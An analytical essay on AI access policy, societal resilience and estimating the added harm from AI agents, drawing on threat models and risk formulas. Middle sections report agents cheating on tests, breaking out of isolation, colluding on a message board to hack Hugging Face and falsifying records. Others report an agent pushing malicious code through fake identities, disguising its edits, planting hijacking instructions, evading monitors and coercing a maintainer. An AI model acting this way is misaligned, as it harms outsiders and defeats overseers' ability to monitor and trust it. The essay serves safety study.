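They trace harm through five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Their examples include these:

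| | Attack on power or health systems | Manipulation of an election |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International agreements to trace and prosecute attackers | Laws against interference, and checks that a person is behind each social media account |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws, and networks for sharing warnings | Public awareness campaigns, and records of where a photograph came from |
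| Remedy | Backup power for hospitals, and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid | Open investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote |

The scheme is useful because it shows what remains possible after a safeguard fails. If a model is already on thousands of private computers, nobody can stop the people who have it from asking it for help with an intrusion, but a hospital with its own generator can keep treating patients if the intrusion cuts off its power.

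Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by repeatedly identifying risks, choosing and carrying out responses, and checking whether they worked. They warn that adaptation can be slow. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood, and AI changes much faster. They therefore present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, and their recommendations include releasing the most advanced systems in stages, testing them beforehand and requiring incident reports.

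Later work has taken up the idea. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure a society's resilience to AI risks. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a resilience programme at the UK government's AI Security Institute that studies, among other things, whether autonomous agents could destabilise financial markets. Casper and Mindermann report that the Singapore meeting made resilience a research priority in its own right because prevention alone had proved insufficient.

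### If preparation fails

A buffer helps only if it is long enough, and Toner does not promise that it will be. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. Power and water companies might find the necessary changes too hard. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She still thinks making the most of the buffer is a better aim than restricting access. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly argue that if restriction gains only a few months, building resilience becomes the urgent priority. Their argument is a good reason to start immediately, but it does not show that a few months are enough.

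The buffer may already be running out in biology. In April 2025, Toner judged that it had begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. By August 2026, Casper and Mindermann reported that models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people could consistently bypass the models' safeguards. If those scores translate into real help for novices, much of the buffer was gone in less than a year and a half.

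A short delay can still prevent a lot of harm. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes a rough estimate that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Lambert doubts that open weights would give everyone such power, because he estimates that running a model of that size takes around 100 specialised chips and $10,000 a day. But he accepts that hacking might be a line that open releases should not cross. These estimates are too uncertain to establish how large the danger is, but they suggest that a rule of releasing models unless someone has demonstrated harm needs an exception for those with a large and sudden advance in hacking ability.

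Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has done little to build resilience. They say this is because resilience needs new laws, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which the government finds difficult, whereas a restriction may need only a decision by the president and its immediate burden falls on AI companies. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget, which is the opposite of what both views require.

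Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, because a country that relied on restriction alone would suffer more when restriction failed. They are probably right, but this does not protect a hospital in the meantime. If the money for better defences does not come, open release leaves the hospital with its old defences against better-equipped attackers. A delay solves this only if somebody pays for the repairs while it lasts.

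Both views are weakest on a failure that society could not tolerate even once. Evidence of marginal risk normally builds up from incidents, but with an engineered pandemic the first incident could be the catastrophe. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to giving "speculative" risks low priority and to delaying preparation for risks that are not immediate.

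Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong. Disease monitoring meets that standard, but publishing the weights of a model that might be catastrophically dangerous doesn't, because nobody can undo it. They partly accept this point, saying that open release could make a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, harder to control. They advise governments to promote openness cautiously and be ready to change course, but a change of course would affect only later models. Their argument about bioweapons is stronger. They say controls on dangerous materials and equipment work whether the attacker's information came from a model or a library, though how reassuring this is depends on how hard the controls are to evade.

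Toner says her argument does not cover loss of control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools in the wrong hands, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptations for a gradual loss of control, including limits on automated decisions, human approval where the stakes are high, and removing harmful AI systems from positions of authority, but these measures work only while people can still enforce them.

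## The case that agents can do serious harm without a malicious user

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and an agent that a British government institute was testing tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software. Neither operator had asked for an attack on outsiders, and any scheme for vetting users would have approved both. Both camps in the debate over access focus on who should have a capable agent and when, but people who worry mainly about unintended harm from agents think policies aimed at bad actors don't cover cases like these.

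### Mythos Preview as a control problem

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) ask what a model like Claude Mythos Preview does when it has "a difficult goal, some autonomy, and imperfectly enforced constraints". They think it is a mistake to treat the model as a hacking tool that might fall into the wrong hands, as Krishnan did.

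Their evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview escaped a restricted environment and then posted about it on public websites. In another case, someone asked the model to end one job and it ended several. Anthropic calls the final version "greatly improved" but says that reckless and deceptive behaviour has not completely disappeared.

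Anthropic also describes Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model and the one that carries the most alignment risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object that climbers choose their guide, whereas most people exposed to a powerful AI system are more like passengers on an aircraft it is helping to fly. Their objection fits the July incidents, whose victims had not hired any agent.

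They also cite sabotage tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The model did not sabotage anything when it started a task from scratch. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors did, and frequently disguised this.

"Loss of control" is too strong a term for some of this. Shutting down too many jobs is a nuisance, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and the sabotage test nudged the model toward sabotage. But Verma and Tkeshelashvili's argument does not depend on the model having secret aims. They point out that control can also fail when an agent pursues an ordinary task too broadly.

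They conclude that developers cannot rely mainly on testing before release. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview's private reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested. Anthropic had added a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, yet the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that use began. They therefore want developers to release models in stages, monitor them in use, handle incidents systematically and periodically renew permission to operate.

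### Error, hijacking and harmful means

An agent can harm people against its user's wishes in three main ways, and each needs a different remedy.

In an honest error, the agent misreads or disregards an instruction and has permissions broad enough for the mistake to cause harm. The usual example is a coding agent from the company Replit. Digitalis recounts that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze, despite instructions to change nothing without permission. The mistake would have been harmless if the agent had only been able to read the database.

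Someone malicious other than the user can hijack an agent by planting text in material the agent retrieves, which security researchers call prompt injection. This is hard to prevent because the user's request and the retrieved material both reach the model as text. Screening users does not help, since the user has done nothing wrong.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili suspect that hijackers could exploit Mythos Preview's tendency to continue sabotage by planting text that supplies the first steps. They add that a user might accidentally do the same by pasting in the wrong material. This is plausible, but AISI's test does not establish it, because the testers presented the earlier steps as the model's own work rather than as a stranger's text in an email.

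An agent can also understand its task and still choose harmful means to complete it. Both July incidents were mainly of this kind. Clearer instructions may help, but a more capable agent can find more ways to reach its goal, including more that its user would have forbidden.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, sent two of its staff and a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days.

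In early July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into practice software through a specified flaw. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. They were supposed to work in isolation. The designers had mistakenly made some of the exercises impossible, and agents stuck on those started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents and set up a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

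The agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any exercise. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers the agents already had would probably have passed.

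They did so even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task and unethical. They justified it by writing that the research would be useful to everyone on the board and that they should help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. Some gathered information for the rest at the risk of failing their own exercise. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. METR thinks that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. This makes the collective harms that Casper and Mindermann list less hypothetical.

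The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. METR found clear signs of this in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications it saw were small tests, and the stated aim was always to fool the scorer, but the same records would still mislead a human investigator.

By 11 July the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moving through its internal systems. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. The agents had also been using computing power rented by an unrelated customer of a cloud company. METR's report does not include a measure of the total damage, because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach. The agreement also let OpenAI remove confidential information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise. METR used AI agents for much of the reading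 and says they are often unreliable, so the counts are approximate. The main sequence of events is better supported because it is based on messages from the agents involved in the breach.

### The UK test and its replays

In a routine test in late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

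In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left hidden instructions to try to hijack other people's AI coding assistants. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

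The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Its staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on someone being careful, with no technical barrier as a backup.

The agent was trying to finish the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it look as though no permitted solution existed, but the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed. At first, AISI could not tell whether the agent had treated its victims as real. In its reasoning, the agent called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

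AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection, starting from the notes the agent was using just before it submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They added up to 16 statements to the notes, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the agent continue. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would hurt anyone.

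Once about four facts about the maintainer had been added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 facts added. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. The explicit ban was much more effective than the facts, but a 12% failure rate is too high for a rule that protects strangers.

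The same gap between answers and actions appeared in six of the seven models in the main comparison, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI planted by the testers. But many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 bad arguments like this, all of which supported the conclusion that let the agent carry on. They hypothesize that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, but they had no access to Anthropic's training records.

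They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises, each beginning after earlier attempts had failed, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked in its written reasoning for the main reason.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
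| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low score can have an innocent or a worrying explanation. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mostly because of practical difficulties, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Anthropic's newer models scored much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that their behaviour was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about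 whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool responses were fabricated.

### From test agents to public ones

These tests were very different from ordinary use, such as asking Muse to sell a bicycle. AISI deliberately gave its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. iTnews reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation and without the filters built into Fable 5. Both sets of agents had already been told to break into something, so attacking a further target was a smaller step than it would be for a shopping agent. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no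 evidence on how far their findings extend beyond hacking exercises, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

Anthropic's search of its own records suggests that serious cases are rare. After finding that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in total and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million does not give the risk, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training, and an agent with no internet connection could not have attacked anyone. The first search had also missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised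 real-world systems during testing* (2026).

Some of the underlying faults do appear in more ordinary work. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6, a model it sells to the public, had in rare cases sent unauthorised emails to complete a task (quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*). Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI figure that in 0.76% of the traffic from its staff's everyday use of agents, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation. That share is small, but an agent that mistakes its owner's real accounts for a simulation has less reason to be careful with them.

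The conditions of AISI's test are also less unusual for agents run at home than for hosted ones. Someone who connects OpenClaw to an open-weight model may well give it open internet access, and no company filters what passes between the model and its tools. Open-weight models are less capable than Mythos 5 was in July, which limits what these agents can do for now. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about a product like Muse, but better evidence about what agents run at home might do as open-weight models improve.

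### Harm from agents people already use

The best-known case involves an OpenClaw agent that went by MJ Rathbun. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. The agent then published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic (2026), in an overview of its research on agents that summer, accepts the incident as genuine and describes the article as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his mind.

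That is good support for the outline of the story, but how to classify the incident is less certain. If the agent produced the attack on its own, it is a clear case of harmful means in a public setting. If its owner asked for the attack or set the agent up to be combative, it is closer to harassment with a new tool. Readers can't tell which from a published article, and only the owner's instructions and the agent's logs could settle it. Either way, Shambaugh was harmed without having agreed to deal with an agent.

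The other documented cases are similar in scale. Replit's agent destroyed data, and Muse gave a stranger Matt Robb's address. These incidents harmed the people concerned, but none was close to a catastrophe.

Some evidence points the other way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, monitored OpenClaw on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found that reading other agents' posts did not clearly make it less safe. In separate experiments, however, some agents that were allowed to build up their own memories and tools gradually developed unsafe habits, and written safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

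Harm from agents may be more common than a short list of incidents suggests, because many victims have no reason to report an agent's mistake or no way of knowing that an agent made it. If three million people each gave an agent ten tasks a week, and one task in a million went badly wrong, there would be 30 bad outcomes every week, most of them too small to make the news. At that volume, a very low failure rate is important for any agent that can move money or contact strangers.

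### Are these ordinary failures?

Some security specialists see little new here. Willison was surprised mainly that AISI had run its agents without restricting their network access. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the internet was open and the filters were off. On this view, an agent is powerful software that sometimes does the wrong thing, and engineers have long limited the damage from such software by keeping backups, granting each program as little access as it needs, and requiring a person's approval for anything irreversible.

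AISI's own account largely supports him. AISI says its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and its remedies are conventional: tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each exercise has a permitted solution. The agents never broke out of the environment AISI had built, so a network block would have stopped the episode whatever the model's reasoning. Such a block is a stronger form of permission than the "DO NOT ATTACK" note. The maintainer's code review was also an ordinary precaution, and would have worked equally well against a human attacker.

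The argument fits the Hugging Face attack less well because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents. Axios notes that the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which Anthropic's models had not needed to do. Better isolation is still the right response, but it has to hold against hundreds of agents that are good at finding flaws and share what they find.

Monitoring also becomes less reliable if a model's reasoning makes a harmful act look innocent. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an incident involving Mythos 5 for this reason. A monitor that checks an agent's actions without relying on its reasoning avoids this weakness, but may not reliably distinguish legitimate actions from harmful ones.

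The known remedies also make agents less useful. A test agent can often work without internet access, but an agent that books trains needs it. If a user has to approve every message, the agent may save her little work. One compromise is to let an agent browse freely but require it to ask before it pays, publishes or deletes anything. That would have protected Shambaugh if the agent's owner had read the article and declined to publish it.

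These failures can be serious even if they are ordinary, and a known remedy works only if somebody applies it. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all employ specialists in this problem, yet all three left gaps. Each OpenClaw owner is responsible for closing such gaps and may not know they exist.

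## How to assess the harm an agent could add

The July incidents show that agents can attack strangers' computers, but not how much harm agents will add in a year or which attackers they will help most. Before estimating either, assessors need a threat model detailed enough for someone else to disagree with it.

### Building a threat model

A complete threat model names the actor, the goal, the actor's resources, the general stages of the attack, the obstacles, the stage an agent makes easier, and the loss. For a gang that extorts small companies, it might look like this:

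| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Actor | Five people with an informal leader |
| Goal | Quick money |
| Resources | A few hundred thousand dollars, rented servers, bought hacking tools |
| Stages | Research a victim, get in, spread through the network, lock the files, make the victim pay |
| Obstacles | Updated software, alert staff, backups, police |
| What the agent makes easier | Researching the victim, which improves the odds of getting in |
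| Loss | The ransom, repairs and days without business |

The row about the agent needs the most care, because help matters little at a stage where attackers already succeed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the gang has a 50% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of spreading, an 80% chance of locking the files and a 50% chance of making the victim pay. It must succeed at all four stages, so its overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%. An agent that always got in would raise this to 20%, but one that always locked the files would raise it only to 12.5%. If half the victims can restore their files from backups and refuse to pay, even an agent that succeeded at every technical stage could raise the overall chance to at most 50%.

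Multiplying like this works only for stages that attackers cannot avoid. If the gang has two independent ways of getting in, and each works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%. Closing one way in cuts the gang's overall chance from about 10% to 6%, not to zero. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses both rules in its model of cyber-attacks.

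With a few changes, the same table works for unintended harm by agents. The actor is an ordinary user with a routine task, the agent's permissions replace the gang's resources, and the obstacles are safeguards such as approval buttons and backups.

### Describing the attacker

The gang comes from a profile in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which tries to make descriptions of attackers precise enough to test against. Its survey of 12 AI developers' safety policies found that most descriptions are vague. Microsoft's policy mentions a "low-skilled actor" without defining it, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe attackers. One of the most specific descriptions comes from Magic, a small developer, and features a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Major developers of open-weight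 models, such as DeepSeek, have largely published no such descriptions, although they cannot withdraw a model after release.

The taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. The levels are based on real cases where possible. For example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

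These details change what a tester should do. The taxonomy compares the gang with a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone, has almost no money but can use a shared university laboratory, and is willing to spend months on a plan. A label like "moderately capable" would fit both. The gang knows little about its targets, so the test should measure whether a model speeds up that research over several sessions. The microbiologist already has the knowledge, so the test should measure help with planning and use trained scientists, not students, as participants.

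The levels can be difficult to apply. The microbiologist's profile lists the second level of AI skill, although minimal experience beyond consumer chatbots sounds like the lowest. The gang's profile describes its fluency as "intermediate" but lists the level called advanced. The taxonomy also covers only what people are able to do, so an analyst needs other sources for their motives and for how many such people exist.

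### Looking at the whole release

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* puts the attacker in a wider setting. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules. The framework asks developers to consider four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people run the model
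- the threat source, meaning the person, fault or accident that could set off the harm
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do that makes the harm possible
- societal resilience

A release crosses the line when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a well-prepared society but not in a badly prepared one. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply to open weights, which people in every country can download on the same day. The standard would have to be based on what the least prepared countries can absorb, a point missing from the framework.

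The framework's most useful addition is its account of how attackers affect one another. It sorts them into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for everyone. A profile of one attacker working alone would leave this out. Under the framework, developers should therefore judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could make it do, as OpenAI tried to do with a worst-case test of gpt-oss-120b.

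The analysis puts each model in a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) or a red zone (no release for now). According to the framework, small additions to risk can also build up over successive releases. Ten releases that each raised the total risk by a seemingly negligible 2% would together raise it by 22%.

The framework has no formula for deciding which zone a model belongs in. It relies on a "holistic judgment", so two honest developers could place the same model in different zones. It also leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, though Narayanan and Kapoor were less sure about that.

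### Putting a number on the harm

SaferAI, a research organisation, builds its models of cybercrime from four quantities. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply them:

**expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × loss per success**

The marginal risk of an agent is the result with the agent minus the result without it. The following table applies this formula to gangs like the one above, using only invented numbers.

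| | Without agents | With agents | With agents on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 300 | 150 |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $45 million | $22.5 million |

In the middle column, agents attract new groups and let each group attack more often. The average loss falls because the new groups go after smaller companies, but total harm rises by $25 million. In the last column, defenders use agents too and halve the attackers' chance of success, so the net rise is only $2.5 million. If defenders cut that chance below about 4.4%, total harm would be lower than before agents existed.

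Total dollar losses rise only slightly, but the number of victims rises from 100 to 150. The additional victims are mostly small firms, which may find a loss of $150,000 harder to survive.

As in Kapoor and colleagues' method, the estimate of added harm depends heavily on what the new agent is compared with. Suppose criminals using a similar agent that is already available cause $40 million of harm a year, and a new release brings the total to $45 million. The release adds $5 million, even if the total is $25 million higher than it would be without AI. The $5 million is relevant to whether a developer should release this model, and the $25 million to whether AI has made crime worse. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous hacking ability specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's specifies no comparison.

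Anterola and colleagues also did this type of calculation for the whole world. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). They estimated that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a paid service. About 73% of that would come from common crimes such as phishing and fraudulent business emails, where they think defenders' AI is most mature. If that AI prevented half the added harm from those crimes, the total added would fall to $43.1 billion.

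They then multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through a service counts as 1, vetted access as less, and open weights possibly as more. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion would require controls that cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, a specific target that an auditor can check. But the team chose most of the inputs itself and describes them as illustrative. Its conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm holds across the tenfold range in the starting figure, but still depends on the team's assumptions about how much AI increases the number and success of attacks.

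### Why averages mislead for rare catastrophes

The formula gives the same score to the 100 extortion cases in the first column of the table and to a $20 billion attack with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, because each causes $20 million of expected harm a year. But the extortion cases are a steady cost that insurance can spread. The attack would cost nothing in almost every year, but if it happened, the losses would overwhelm everyone at once.

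We can also learn very little about the second threat from experience. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 a year, the probability of ten years without one is 99%. If the true chance were ten times higher, the probability would still be about 90%. Ten years without an attack would therefore hardly help us tell which chance is right, even though the expected harm differs by a factor of ten. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for incidents before restricting a capability, and for anyone who wants to restrict one because of a precise-looking estimate of catastrophe.

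Murray and colleagues admit that their method handles such extremes poorly, because experts struggle to account for them when estimating an average. They note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. That would be clearly better than a single total, which can fall even as the chance of disaster rises. For example, better spam filters could save more money than a slightly higher chance of a long blackout adds in expected losses, so the total would fall.

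Very large losses already occur. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. That trend began before capable agents existed, so it belongs in the baseline.

### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single kind of study supplies all four terms of the formula.

| Evidence | Term it informs | Why it may be too low | Why it may be too high |
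|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Chance of success, often at one stage | Too little effort to get the model's best work; a model that recognises the test | No defenders responding |
| Controlled uplift trials | Chance of success; attempts, if the agent saves time | Short sessions and unfamiliar tools | Comparison with people who have no AI at all |
| Incident records | Actors, attempts and loss | Attacks that nobody notices or reports | Blaming AI for harm that would have happened anyway |
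| Expert estimates | Any term | Judging future models by past ones | Judging by a few striking cases |
| Quantitative models | All four together | Routes of attack left out | Defenders' reactions left out |

Capability tests are cheap and repeatable, but the target often doesn't respond to the attack. On a real network, someone may notice the intruder, disconnect a machine or change the passwords during the attack. A model that succeeds against an undefended practice network might fail against a modest security team, so its score does not measure its chance of success in a real attack.

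Weak elicitation, by contrast, can make a test understate the harm. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, for instance by giving it better tools, more computing power or more attempts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts, and about an 87% chance in 100. A test that stops at five may represent a hurried amateur fairly well, but it badly understates what a patient group with money could do. The most practical advice in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* is to match the budget, time and technical effort of a test to the attacker testers have in mind. Anterola and colleagues likewise want testers to set the computing budget in advance for any threshold based on a cyber range, because models do better with more computing power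 and nobody has yet found where the improvement stops.

Small samples are another problem. If a model completes an exercise in two of ten runs, its estimated success rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56%. The formula gives nearly 20 times as much harm at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Tests are even less reliable when models recognise them, as some may have done in the replays of the British incident. Running a test more times does not help, because the same error affects every run. A bad result is therefore more informative than a good one, since an agent that does something dangerous in a test is clearly capable of it, while the absence of dangerous behaviour may be due to the test itself.

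#### Trials with people

Controlled trials measure what people can do with an agent, which is closer to what matters for misuse. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing, which means finding weaknesses in a client's systems by breaking into them with permission. They paired participants by experience and gave an AI coding agent to one randomly chosen member of each pair. Everyone spent eight hours on an identical practice network.

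| | With the agent | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness on an internal machine | 13 of 20 people | 3 of 20 people | No |
| Attempts on forbidden targets | 505 in total | 8 in total | 73 |

The person with the agent did better in 18 of the 20 pairs, although the highest individual score belonged to someone without AI. The last column shows a single run of the agent alone. It scored higher than the average person who used the agent, but never got past the machines exposed to the outside. With a person directing it, the same agent reached the internal network most of the time, a danger that a test of the agent alone would have missed.

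The rise from 15% to 65% is good evidence about one stage of an attack on one network, but it doesn't measure how many criminals would try or what their victims would lose. The participants without the agent had no AI, whereas real attackers can already choose among many models, so the difference overstates what any one new release would add. A biology trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also includes experts and AI models working alone as comparison groups, which makes it easier to separate the person's contribution from the model's.

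The last row of the table concerns unintended harm. Fifteen of the 20 people with the agent made at least one attempt on a target they did not have permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without it. Four people accounted for 87% of the attempts in the agent group. The participants were professionals and other experienced testers doing an authorised job, so the result supports the view that vetting users is not enough. It probably overstates the problem for ordinary errands, because the participants' task was to break into systems.

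A trial can also show that AI makes people perform worse. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement. The objection is fair, but the word is now too common to drop.

#### Records of real attacks

Incident records are the only evidence here that comes from actual victims, and they are the best source for the loss per success. They are a poor source for the other terms because companies may hide attacks to protect their reputations, and attackers mostly publicise their successes. An analyst who knows of 100 successful attacks but not whether there were 500 or 5,000 attempts cannot calculate the chance of success.

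Reported losses are clearly only part of the total, and the undercount can be very large. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of their $500 billion estimate. That estimate is global and includes spending on defence, so the gap is not all due to underreporting.

Records also distort the picture of which models criminals use, because nobody can search for abuse of models that people run on their own computers. A published list may contain mostly hosted models because those are the ones investigators can check.

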